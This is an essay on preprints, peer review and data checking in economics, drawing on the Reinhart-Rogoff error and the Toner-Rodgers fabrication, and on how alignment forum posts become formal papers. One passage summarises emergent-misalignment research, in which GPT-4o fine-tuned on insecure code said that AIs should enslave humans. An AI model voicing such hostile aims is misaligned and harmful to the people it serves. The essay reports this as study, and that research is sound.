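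Governments were then arguing about whether to cut spending after the financial crisis. Paul Ryan in the US Congress, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn all cited the paper, according to *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, an LSE article by one of the paper's critics. Ryan's 2013 budget plan described the evidence as "conclusive" and cited nothing else on how high debt affects growth. Reinhart and Rogoff had shown only that high debt and slow growth went together, and slow growth can also increase debt by reducing tax revenue.

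Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and two of his professors tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's averages but couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online, but not the exact series, years and methods they had used. They sent Herndon and his colleagues the original spreadsheet on 4 April 2013. Eleven days later, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) issued a working paper, *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, which put average growth at 2.2% when public debt was above 90% of GDP.

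They objected to three things:

- A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet when it should have run to row 49. This dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, three of which had years with debt above 90%.
- The averages left out 14 early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, all of them with debt above 90%.
- Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years first and then gave every country equal weight. Britain's 19 years of high debt, with growth of 2.4%, counted as much as New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Someone had also copied that figure as 7.9%.

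The country averages that Herndon and colleagues list are enough to redo the correction one step at a time.

| Cumulative change | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| Use all five of New Zealand's high-debt years | 1.4% |
| Put back Australia, Belgium and Canada | 1.9% |
| Weight countries by their number of years | 2.2% |

The weighting hardly matters when the corrections are made in this order. But if we change only the weighting, growth rises from −0.1% to 1.7%, and the weighting looks like the main problem. The missing years and the equal weighting of countries made each other worse, because one bad year in New Zealand could count for a seventh of the result only if its other four years were missing and every country counted equally. The spreadsheet mistake, which made the episode famous, lowered the average by only about 0.3 percentage points.

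There is also a case for equal weighting, because 19 consecutive years in one country aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence. Herndon and colleagues accept this, but think Reinhart and Rogoff should have explained the choice. With all the data included, equal weighting gives 1.9%, which would have caused much less excitement.

### What survived the correction

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet mistake at once. In their first reply, which the Institute for New Economic Thinking posted as *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they called the error sobering but denied that it significantly affected their central message. They also denied choosing data to suit the result. They said their debt series still had gaps when they wrote the paper, and they defended giving countries equal weight.

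The explanation about gaps is a little hard to reconcile with the paper. A separate table covering one to two centuries shows fast growth in Australia and New Zealand at very high debt, which the text dates to just after the Second World War. So data for at least some of the missing years seem to have been available for one table but not used for the other.

On 5 May 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff issued a formal correction with a worksheet, *Errata* (2013). The journal did not retract the paper, as Retraction Watch acknowledged in *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013).

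They had a point about the central message, depending on what that message was. In the corrected figures, growth is 3.2% when debt is between 60% and 90% of GDP and 2.2% when debt is higher. The original paper reported about the same one-point gap in median growth, which a single terrible year distorts less easily than the mean. The gap matters because an economy that grows one percentage point more slowly for ten years ends up about 9% smaller.

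The original averages showed growth dropping sharply once debt passed 90% of GDP, which a politician could have cited as a line that no government should cross. The corrected averages showed no such drop. When Herndon and colleagues split the top group in two, growth was 2.4% with debt between 90% and 120% of GDP and 1.6% above 120%. The sharpest decline was between no debt and debt of 30%. From 2000 to 2009, countries above 90% even grew slightly faster than those between 60% and 90%.

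All of these errors got through both the working paper series and the proceedings issue. A referee could not have seen the formula in a manuscript, but some clues were visible. For debt between 60% and 90% of GDP, average growth was 2.8% in the working paper's table and about 3.4% in the journal's chart. Growth in Australia and New Zealand after the war was another clue. A careful referee might have asked about either and obtained the spreadsheet three years before Herndon did.

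The critique also appeared first as a working paper and then in a journal. Four referees reviewed it, and the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* published it online on 24 December 2013, eight months after the working paper and long after Reinhart and Rogoff had issued their correction. The working paper had a small error too, in a table that gives 75 observations behind the −0.1% figure. The text correctly gives 71.

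### Toner-Rodgers on AI and materials discovery

Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a second-year PhD student at MIT when his paper made him famous. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment in which a large, unnamed US company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. He claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovation. The best scientists supposedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. He also claimed that 82% of the scientists enjoyed their work less.

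Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from November 2025, reconstructed much of what happened:

- June 2024: Toner-Rodgers presents early results to about two dozen students and professors at MIT. Daron Acemoglu, who will win a Nobel prize that autumn, is in the room.
- November 2024: He presents the paper at an NBER seminar, where it goes down well. Someone cites it in testimony to Congress.
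- December 2024: He posts it on arXiv, and *Nature* highlights it. On 30 December Lahart (2024), in *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, quotes Acemoglu calling it "fantastic" and the MIT labour economist David Autor saying he was "floored".
- 5 January 2025: Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, e-mails Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper's integrity.
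- 31 January: Corning, a materials company, files a complaint over the web address corningresearch.com. The UN agency that handles the case finds that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.
- February: Acemoglu and Autor take the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee, which investigates in confidence.
- 16 May: MIT disowns the paper and says that its author is no longer at the university.
- 20 May: arXiv's administrators withdraw the paper.

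Elkan, who had run machine learning teams at Amazon, thought the tool was too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He could think of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and he couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret. Both later told the *Journal* that they had run no such experiment and shared no data with Toner-Rodgers.

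MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Because of student privacy laws, it doesn't say what the committee found. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real but that he had faked the agreement to use them because the company had wanted to pull out. Dugan and Lahart concluded that he had apparently invented the entire study. They also saw two early drafts, which gave different numbers of teams for the company's scientists, 421 in April 2024 and 221 in September.

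The paper had been submitted to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which never published it. MIT wrote to both the journal and arXiv. The materials scientist Ben Shindel writes in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on his blog The BS Detector, that Toner-Rodgers's website said the journal had given him a revise-and-resubmit. The only public evidence for this seems to be Toner-Rodgers's own word.

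### Whether early circulation did the damage

A rule against relying on papers until a journal has reviewed them would have changed little in Reinhart and Rogoff's case. The proceedings version came out about four months after the working paper with the same −0.1% in it, and most of the political use came later. A journal with full refereeing would have taken longer. Its referees might have followed up the clues, but they might equally have asked for another ten countries. If Lind's spreadsheet had left out five schools, the referee who wanted a second city probably wouldn't have noticed.

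The rule would have done much more against Toner-Rodgers, whose influence came entirely from an unreviewed paper. Outsiders seem to have treated praise from two eminent professors as a kind of review. Daniel (2025), *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, repeated that praise on MIT's website on 10 January, five days after Elkan's e-mail.

But if Toner-Rodgers had shown the paper only to the journal, Shindel thinks it would have passed peer review, because the most obvious faults were in the materials science and the reviewers would have been economists. For example, the paper measured how new each material was by comparing crystal structures, which is hard even for specialists. It applied one scale to metals, polymers and everything else, and the results looked suspiciously like a chart from a study of drugs. Shindel was writing after MIT had disowned the paper, when its faults were easier to see,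 but an economics editor could easily have sent it to three labour economists.

Economists had clues in their own field too. One table gives an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 and marks it as significant at the 1% level. The ratio is 1.86, which is too low for significance even at the usual 5% level. A good referee would have pointed this out, and in an ordinary revision the author would have corrected it. But revision depends on the author trying to get the right answer. With an invented study, the referees' comments would mostly have shown Toner-Rodgers which parts weren't convincing yet.

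### Whether open circulation caught the faults

The best evidence for open circulation is that Elkan read the paper within weeks and saw the problem. An economics journal probably wouldn't have chosen him as a referee, and with open circulation no editor had to guess which kind of expert the paper needed.

He also read it when it was most famous. A fake with 20 readers might never have reached anyone who knew how many scientists Corning employs. It would also have done less harm, so this kind of checking at least roughly targets the papers that matter most. We can rely on it much less for papers that a few specialists cite and build on without much public attention.

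Elkan's warning also stayed private. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, in the four months between his e-mail and MIT's statement, Toner-Rodgers presented the paper at a materials research workshop, and the Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank cited it. Shindel argues that arXiv should allow comments, so that a materials scientist's objections could reach the economists reading the paper. That would probably have helped. MIT had good reasons to investigate confidentially, since an accusation of fraud can end a career and may be wrong. But a commenter could have pointed out, without accusing anyone, that the crystal comparison made no sense.

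Open circulation worked poorly as a check on Reinhart and Rogoff's paper. The paper was public for more than three years, and Herndon and colleagues found over 500 works in Google Scholar that mentioned it, but the mistake came to light only when someone outside the original project opened the spreadsheet. Herndon and colleagues had already used the public data to get results close to their own final ones, so an outsider could see that the published results didn't match. Without the spreadsheet, though, they couldn't tell whose mistake it was.

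We can't tell from two cases how often either tier catches a bad paper. Both are well known because someone found their faults, and influential papers that nobody has checked may have similar ones. The cases do suggest that access to a paper doesn't guarantee access to its working files, and that economists had shared papers much more freely than those files.

### What journals check now

Leading economics journals have since made authors' data and code part of publication. Since 2019, the American Economic Association's data editor and staff have checked these files before its journals publish an article. These checks add about eight weeks at *AER: Insights*. *Econometrica* and the *Review of Economic Studies* also have data editors.

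The staff typically check that the authors say where each dataset came from and how others can get it, that the files are complete, and that the code runs and produces the numbers in the article. If the data are confidential, the staff may be unable to run the code themselves. They can ask someone with access to run it, or accept only the code and instructions on how to apply for the data.

These checks don't cover whether the analysis makes sense. The original debt spreadsheet would have passed unless somebody also looked at the formula, because rerunning it would have produced the published −0.1%. The benefit would have come afterwards, because anyone could have downloaded the file in 2010 and checked it themselves. Herndon and colleagues also recommend writing the analysis as code instead of using a spreadsheet. A script can contain the same mistake, but it is easier to see there, and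 nobody has to copy New Zealand's growth rate from one sheet to another by hand.

The Toner-Rodgers paper would have been harder to catch. Running his code, if he had any, would probably have exposed the wrong significance levels. But a determined faker can invent the raw data too, and then everything reproduces. He could also have asked for an exception because the data belonged to a company, and he had a forged agreement to support the request. Asking the company, through an address he didn't supply, would have been simpler and would have worked. Dugan and Lahart report that MIT's economists have discussed looking at the raw data behind students' papers, which could help if somebody also confirms where the data came from.

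Journals also check late, usually once a paper is almost accepted, when many economists have already read and used the working paper. Lind posted her working paper in October 2018, and a journal would have asked for her files around November 2021. If she had posted the files with the working paper, anyone who doubted her result could have started checking them three years earlier.

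## Alignment posts that became formal papers

Lind's working paper was a full paper when she posted it, so she could send the same file to a journal. An alignment researcher who starts with a forum post usually has to write the paper afterwards. Four ideas that began as posts show how much work this can take. In a fifth case, the authors avoided that work by writing the paper first.

| Work | First post | Full paper | Peer-reviewed version |
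|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of Goodhart's law | December 2017 | March 2018 | None known |
| Arguments for agent foundations | June 2020 | January 2022 | None known |
| Grokking | August 2022 | January 2023 | May 2023 |
| Updateless decision theory | August 2009 | July 2015 | 2025 (new proofs) |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2025 and January 2026 |

### Two conversions and the hours they took

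Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. For example, if a city ranks its schools by attendance because it wants to know where pupils learn most, attendance may become a worse guide to learning once schools try to raise it. On 30 December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted a list on LessWrong of four ways this can happen.

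- Regressional: the top school is partly just lucky, perhaps because flu missed it that year.
- Causal: keen pupils both turn up and learn, so making bored pupils turn up may teach them very little.
- Extremal: attendance goes with learning in the usual range, but at 100% sick children are coming in and infecting everyone else.
- Adversarial: a school that wants a better rank marks absent pupils as present.

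David Manheim, a policy researcher who had also written about Goodhart's law, pushed to turn the post into a paper. He and Garrabrant put it on arXiv on 13 March 2018, ten weeks after the post. Manheim later estimated that discussion around the post had taken about 50 hours and the paper another hundred, shared among several people. They used that time to cover points on which he disagreed with Garrabrant, draw diagrams, polish the text and typeset it in LaTeX. The paper also explains how each mechanism works more precisely than the post did.

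They didn't submit the paper to a journal. By Manheim's count, it got seven citations in its first year and about 50 more in the years after, and he thought the exposure was well worth the effort. Some of those citations would presumably have gone to the post without the paper.

The effort involved is clearer for a paper by Issa Rice and Manheim. In June 2020 Rice posted about agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Researchers disagreed about whether this work would make AI safer, and Rice set out the different reasons people gave for doing it. Rice guessed that the post took less than 20 hours to write, because most of the reading and thinking had been done as part of a larger project.

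Rice logged 89 hours converting the post into a paper. Manheim thought he had added another 20 to 60 hours, and was surprised that the total was probably close to 150. With his estimate, the total is between 109 and 149 hours, so 150 is the high end. Even at the low end, the conversion took more than five times as long as writing the post.

Manheim said much of the time went into writing more, making figures and adding citations, all of which he thought improved the paper. He saw no real value in the time spent changing to a more scholarly style or struggling with margins and diagram software. He didn't say how the 150 hours were divided between the two kinds of work, so we can't tell how much was wasted. The finished paper names four separate arguments for agent foundations, outlines objections to each and draws on interviews with experts.

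The paper reached arXiv in January 2022. When Manheim later described it, Google had not yet indexed any citations to it. He thought that was fine for a conceptual paper, since people now had a more authoritative reference for the arguments.

Conversion can be much cheaper if the posts are nearly finished. Manheim's larger project, which took between 1,000 and 3,000 hours, also began as a series of posts. Editing them into an arXiv report cost a couple of thousand dollars, probably for a few dozen hours of work. The team didn't use LaTeX, and the diagrams were screenshots.

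### The grokking result that arXiv refused twice

Some neural networks first memorize their training examples and do badly on new ones, then much later in training, and fairly suddenly, start getting the new ones right. This is called grokking. On 15 August 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted a detailed explanation of grokking in a small network that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

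They found that the network treats the numbers as angles and adds them by rotating around a circle. Its score for each possible answer $c$ is roughly a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

for a handful of whole numbers $k$, which set how fast each term goes round the circle. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a single $k$, some wrong answers would score almost as well, but they do badly on other values of $k$, so the right answer comes out clearly ahead.

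Nanda's post was a finished piece of research with experiments. He printed it to a PDF and uploaded it to arXiv, whose moderators rejected it because they don't accept blog posts. He also paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, but arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason.

After the first refusal, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that arXiv moderator Tom Dietterich had apparently liked the content. Hendrycks suspected that the formatting was the problem. The second refusal makes this explanation less convincing, although a blog post may still read like one after being converted to LaTeX.

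Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt then joined Nanda and Lieberum on a rewritten paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It appeared on arXiv on 12 January 2023, shortly before the leading machine learning conference ICLR announced its decisions. ICLR accepted the paper and held the conference in May, so the work went from post to reviewed publication in under nine months.

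Much of the evidence was already in the post, but the post also speculated about sudden changes in training in general. The paper makes it clearer what the evidence supports by concentrating on one claim, that researchers can find quantities that change smoothly while the network's accuracy on new examples jumps. One of these quantities measures how well the network does using only the few values of $k$ in its circle method. Another removes those values and measures how much the network still depends on memorized answers. Together they suggest that the circle method develops gradually, well before the jump, and that the network drops its memorized answers later.

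### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong on 13 August 2009. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, credits Dai and Vladimir Nesov as co-inventors, but later authors often name only Dai. UDT has no founding paper whose author list could settle who invented it.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a rule for making choices under which an agent does whatever it would have committed to before it saw its evidence. In an example that Nesov posted in March 2009, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10, so under the standard theories you should refuse. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half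 of $10) and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so an agent following UDT pays.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write Dai's first version as

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; E\big(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\big)$$

Here $o$ is the agent's observation, $a$ is an action, $u$ is the agent's utility, and $\pi^*$ is its policy, which gives an action for each possible observation. The agent calculates the expectation $E$ using the beliefs it had before observing anything.

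This version had a fault, which Dai found. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It knows which of the two choices it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, red looks better now as well, so it can end up with $5. In February 2010 Dai posted a correction, in which the agent chooses the whole policy at once:

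$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E\big(u \mid \pi^*=\pi\big)$$

The correction came six months after the original post, about as long as Lind's second journal took to send her its first referee reports.

Formal papers took much longer. MIRI's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a version of UDT that searches for mathematical proofs of how much utility each policy would bring. But as far as Demski and colleagues knew, nobody had published a proof that an agent using UDT would want to keep using it. They published one in March 2025, 15 years and seven months after Dai's first post.

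Their proof for Dai's corrected version is short. They assume that an agent's payoff depends only on what it does, not on how it decides. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without rewriting. The two have equal payoffs, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues weren't satisfied with this result, because an agent that fixes its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They proved a more interesting result for Dai's first version, but it needs five assumptions, one of which is rather like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

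They call their results "mathematical sketches", and the text is unpolished in places. The main proof relies on assumptions called "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination", but the list of assumptions has only "Faith in Joint Argmax" and "Action Coordination". A reader can work out which assumptions are meant, but a referee would probably have asked for matching names.

Demski then wrote a follow-up with a different formal framework, and reviewers assessed it for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. One reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, wrote in a public summary that the paper's most important contribution might be its definition of a fair decision problem, but warned that the theorems still depend on strong assumptions.

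Very little of this delay was spent turning the post into a paper, since most of the mathematics didn't exist in 2010. But the proof of the corrected version takes only a few lines given the definitions, and somebody could probably have worked it out much earlier. A referee in 2010 might well have asked for a theorem, whereas forum readers may have found the informal argument convincing enough.

The posts are at least still cited years later. Five of the 16 references in *Understanding Trust* are LessWrong posts, four of them from 2009 and 2010.

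### Emergent misalignment, where the paper came first

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues took the opposite route. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AIs should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

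- 24 February 2025: They put the full paper on arXiv.
- 25 February 2025: They post about it on LessWrong, using mostly the paper's abstract and introduction.
- July 2025: They present it at ICML, another leading machine learning conference.
- 14 January 2026: *Nature* publishes a journal article on the effect under a new title, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. It reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

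The whole sequence took less than 11 months, under half the recent average time to acceptance at *Econometrica*. The effect was surprising and easy to explain to outsiders, which must have helped at *Nature*.

ICML's submission deadline was at the end of January, so the paper existed before the post. The post served as an advertisement for the paper, and nobody had to turn the post into a paper afterward. Economists do much the same when they summarize a new working paper on a blog.

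### The case for putting posts on arXiv

In August 2022, ten days after the grokking post, the machine learning researcher Jan Brauner argued on the Alignment Forum that many posts there could easily be on arXiv. Google Scholar would then list them and count their citations, and people outside the alignment community would be more likely to find them. They would also be easier to cite in conference papers and would establish more firmly who had an idea first. Brauner thought submission could take less than an hour if all went well, but added that most LessWrong posts shouldn't be on arXiv.

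A former research consultant who had summarized evidence for governments and companies supported him from experience. The consultant had almost always left out anything that Google Scholar or a similar index didn't cover. A good post might therefore never reach an official who relied on such a summary.

Hendrycks also wanted the best posts on arXiv but set a higher bar. His rule of thumb was that work that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go there. He worried that forum writers would fill arXiv with half-formed thoughts and annoy its moderators. The moderators had told some professors they would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. A researcher's first project usually wouldn't be good enough either. He advised authors to use the standard format of a machine learning conference and to put conceptual work in arXiv's Computers and Society section.

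Rice and Manheim's paper took about 170 hours to write, including Rice's 20 hours on the post. That is well short of the rule's 300 hours, but arXiv accepted the paper. The rule makes more sense if it also counts the earlier thinking, as Manheim suggested for the Goodhart post, but few people could say how many hours they spent thinking.

Others doubted that arXiv was worth the effort. One commenter thought a PDF would add only status, because anyone searching for a topic in AI safety would find the forums first, and a web page is easier to read and search. This is a fair point about readers who already know the field, but Brauner was mainly concerned with those who don't. Another commenter complained that arXiv's moderators disliked independent researchers. Manheim replied that he had posted without an affiliation and had no trouble, even with one paper he now considered poorly researched.

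Nanda's refusals were a stronger objection because they showed that an hour could be a large underestimate. Steven Byrnes had a similar experience. He paid someone to turn his series of posts on brain-like AI into a PDF, which arXiv rejected without explanation. He thought the reasons might have included the single-column layout, casual tone, funny pictures and unusual mix of subjects. He put the PDF on OSF, another research repository, instead.

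A member of the LessWrong team had nearly finished a tool to export posts as academic-looking PDFs, and several commenters were enthusiastic. The tool would save authors from formatting margins, which Manheim disliked, but it couldn't add missing citations or cut speculation.

### How arXiv has tightened its rules

arXiv doesn't peer review papers, but volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject look at each submission before it goes online. According to its *Policies for specific content types*, research articles should be "complete final drafts". It normally refuses opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work, which covers a good deal of what people post on the Alignment Forum. The moderators don't give feedback. Authors can appeal, though arXiv sometimes wants a journal to accept the paper first.

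arXiv's rules have become stricter since Brauner wrote, mainly because AI has made papers so easy to produce. On 31 October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science category would take review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reported that authors have to send proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. According to 404 Media, arXiv described the change mostly as stronger enforcement of existing rules.

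The rule reverses the order of the two tiers for these papers, because peer review now has to come before the preprint. Rice and Manheim's paper surveys arguments from published and informal writing, so today arXiv might well ask for proof of acceptance. The Alignment Journal couldn't easily provide that proof, since it considers only papers already on a preprint server. To submit there, Rice and Manheim would have to use one of the other servers on the journal's list.

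The rule may hit conceptual work especially hard. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated that it could halve the number of papers in Computers and Society, the section Hendrycks recommended for conceptual alignment work. The study found that AI-written text was more common in review papers than in others. But non-review papers, which the rule doesn't cover, are so much more numerous that they included almost six times as many AI-generated papers as the reviews did.

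arXiv has also made it harder for new authors to submit. In 2022 an academic e-mail address was often enough to start submitting. Jones (2026) reports that since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Some newcomers to alignment may know many people on the forums who could endorse them, but others may not. In May, Cole (2026) reported that arXiv would ban researchers for a year if they submitted AI "slop".

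On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That last month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

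A limit of two papers a month is plenty for someone who converts posts as carefully as Rice and Manheim, who spent most of a working month on one conversion. But Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, points out that rejected submissions count towards it. If Nanda's two rejections had come in the same month under this rule, he could not have tried again until the next month.

The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) noted that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so coauthors can take turns. In 2022, commenters suggested paying someone to convert posts into papers and submit them for their authors. The limit would be a bigger problem for that idea, because that person could now submit only two papers a month.

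Avasthi also objects, more generally, that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators can spare. Researchers who work with AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and she thinks this is still human science if people choose the questions and judge the answers. She may be right, but the moderators still have to read the papers, and submissions to arXiv's AI section grew more than sixfold in two years.

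Other servers have had similar trouble. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director said the pause was meant to relieve moderators and allow time to write a policy (Cohen, 2026).

### How a post differs from a working paper

Posts vary so much that any comparison with working papers must be rough. This one is between a typical research post and a typical economics working paper.

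| | Research post | Economics working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Content | One idea, argument or early result | A complete study with data, methods and results |
| Earlier research | Links to a few related posts | A discussion of the literature and a full reference list |
| Objections | Readers raise them in the comments | The authors try to answer them in the text and appendices |
| Reader responses | Public, below the post | Mostly private, by e-mail or at seminars |
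| Work needed before submission to a journal | Weeks of writing | Usually very little |

Posting helps readers by letting them see other people's criticisms, which readers of the Toner-Rodgers paper on arXiv could not. It also helps authors by letting them share an idea while it is still easy to change. Dai corrected UDT within six months partly because he hadn't needed to write a full paper about either version.

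A referee needs a discussion of earlier work to tell what is new, claims precise enough to test, and experiments described fully enough for someone else to repeat. Posts often leave much of this out. The grokking post already had most of it, but still needed months of rewriting.

Economists do this work too, but before they circulate the paper. Lind did it in the year between her seminar and her working paper, because employers were going to judge her on the result. Rice's post had already reached the people most interested in the subject, and no employer was waiting for the paper that the other 89 hours of work would produce.

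## Whether alignment researchers should publish formally

Rice and Manheim put in those hours even though the Alignment Forum's founders thought a forum could do much of a journal's job. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) presented the site as a hub for technical research that would also help newcomers get started. According to a Q&A from the launch, the founders might have put their effort into a conference or a journal twenty years earlier, but they thought a website could offer "much faster and more comprehensive" peer review.

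### Forum comments as peer review

The forum is faster than journals. Readers can comment on a post the day it appears, while even *AER: Insights*, a quick journal, recently took a median of 50 days to decide on papers it sent to referees.

It is harder to say whether forum review is more comprehensive. Nearly three years after its launch, the AI Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or four to five comments per post. The 34 people who answered a survey before the launch had predicted about three. But a comment can be a single sentence, and some of the 9,000 must be authors answering their readers. A referee in economics agrees to read the whole paper and spends about five hours on a report. Forum readers make no such commitment, so many posts could get no serious criticism even with an average of four or five comments.

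One commenter who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought the forum far superior because experts discuss its posts in public but discuss journal articles in private. That helps people who read the comments, but other readers may be better off with a journal, where referees' objections can change the article itself. For example, a blogger examined in detail the methods of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI progress, and found faults, but most of its readers probably never saw the critique. They saw many pages of supporting analysis, which looked like a reason to trust the scenario.

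### Who can read a forum post

In 2023 David Krueger, an academic machine learning researcher, posted on LessWrong about conversations in which he had urged alignment researchers outside academia to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. They replied that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to. Krueger pointed out that they were missing people they didn't know, some of whom might have useful expertise, just as machine learning researchers were beginning to take AI risk seriously. They agreed but said they didn't know how to write such papers, and then that nobody had the time or desire to learn. Krueger concluded that funders should make grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can follow and assess.

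Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that leaving research unpublished protects the people who did it, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and no better-qualified competitor arrives to make their work obsolete. Several commenters objected that anyone can follow a link to a free forum post, while many journals charge for access. One thought boredom was a more likely motive than fear of competition, because academic writing is tedious and people therefore exaggerate its drawbacks. Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of not publishing, whatever the motive.

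Whether there is such an effect depends on how outsiders react when they follow the link. One commenter had shown posts to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed that journals had their reasons for rejecting the work. Others couldn't tell whether a post was wrong, because it wasn't tied closely enough to code or mathematics. A second commenter, who worked in mainstream machine learning, disliked how academics write to impress reviewers but still found research on LessWrong harder to understand than papers. A third complained that forum writers were applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models as if nobody had thought of it before.

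These are only anecdotes, but they come from the readers Krueger wanted to reach, and they suggest that a free post can still be hard for outsiders to approach. Most of them are arguments for clearer writing and better references, which an author can provide without a journal. The commenter from mainstream machine learning recommended arXiv for this reason and called conference reviewing atrocious. Peer review is more useful against the first complaint, since an unknown author can't benefit from a journal's reputation without passing its review.

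### What else the time could buy

Steven Byrnes, who had a PDF of his posts on brain-like AI rejected by arXiv, replied that writing papers takes time away from research. He thought that for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would halve the other work they did, and that the loss would be greater if it changed what they chose to work on. He wanted alignment researchers to spend most of their time improving the work together in their own jargon, as climate modellers do. He thought some outreach was worth doing, but that university researchers like Krueger would continue it anyway and good ideas would reach the wider field through them.

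Byrnes also doubted that a paper was the best way to reach outsiders. He thought a blog post without alignment jargon might reach as many machine learning researchers as a conference paper, for much less work. In two years of full-time alignment work, he had published no peer-reviewed papers on it and had spent barely half his time on neuroscience. Yet he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas in detail than would have if he had spent his outreach time mainly on journal articles. When he read a paper closely and contacted its author, the author sometimes said he might be the first person to read it that closely, apart from close collaborators and the referees.

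This shows that a researcher can reach another field without a paper. But Byrnes could only estimate what would have happened if he had published. Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD, and that most people in alignment don't write to strangers about their papers. For them, the realistic alternative to a journal article may be a post that no neuroscientist sees.

### Who benefits from a paper

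Manheim's main argument was that publication is a public good, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the author. Authors who weigh only their own costs and benefits will therefore publish too little. The founders of the Alignment Journal take a similar view of review, which *An Alignment Journal* calls "a crucial public good".

A little notation helps to show what the argument needs. Suppose a formal paper would bring its author a benefit $b$ and everyone else a benefit $B$. The author could use the same time for other research, which would bring $c$ to the author and $C$ to everyone else. An author who considers only personal benefits writes the paper if $b > c$. The field is better off with the paper if

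$$b + B > c + C$$

Manheim is right that $B$ can be large, but $C$ can be large too, because alignment research is also a public good. This was essentially Byrnes's point. The argument shows that people will do too little of anything whose benefits go mostly to others, but not that they write too few papers compared with posts.

Converting Rice's post into a paper took over five times as long as writing the post. If Rice could have written five more posts of the same quality in that time, the paper would have to be worth more than all five. Rice probably couldn't have, because the first post relied on reading already done for a larger project. Someone with many half-written ideas gives up more by writing a formal paper than someone who has just finished one good experiment.

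Forums in particular may produce too few clear explanations of earlier research. In the survey before the launch, respondents rated how often they wanted to see different kinds of content, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theory averaged 4.4, new machine learning work 4.2, and clearer explanations of earlier research 3.7. The respondents were insiders, who least needed those explanations. If authors write for readers like these, they will write fewer explanations than outsiders could use.

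Manheim also thought that authors misjudge $C$. He wrote that it is easy to believe you are making progress when a referee would quickly show that somebody had already done the work or that you hadn't thought it through. He worried that people who had never written a reviewed paper couldn't judge the trade-off and never acquired the skills. These are good reasons to write one reviewed paper, after which an author can better judge whether the next is worth the time.

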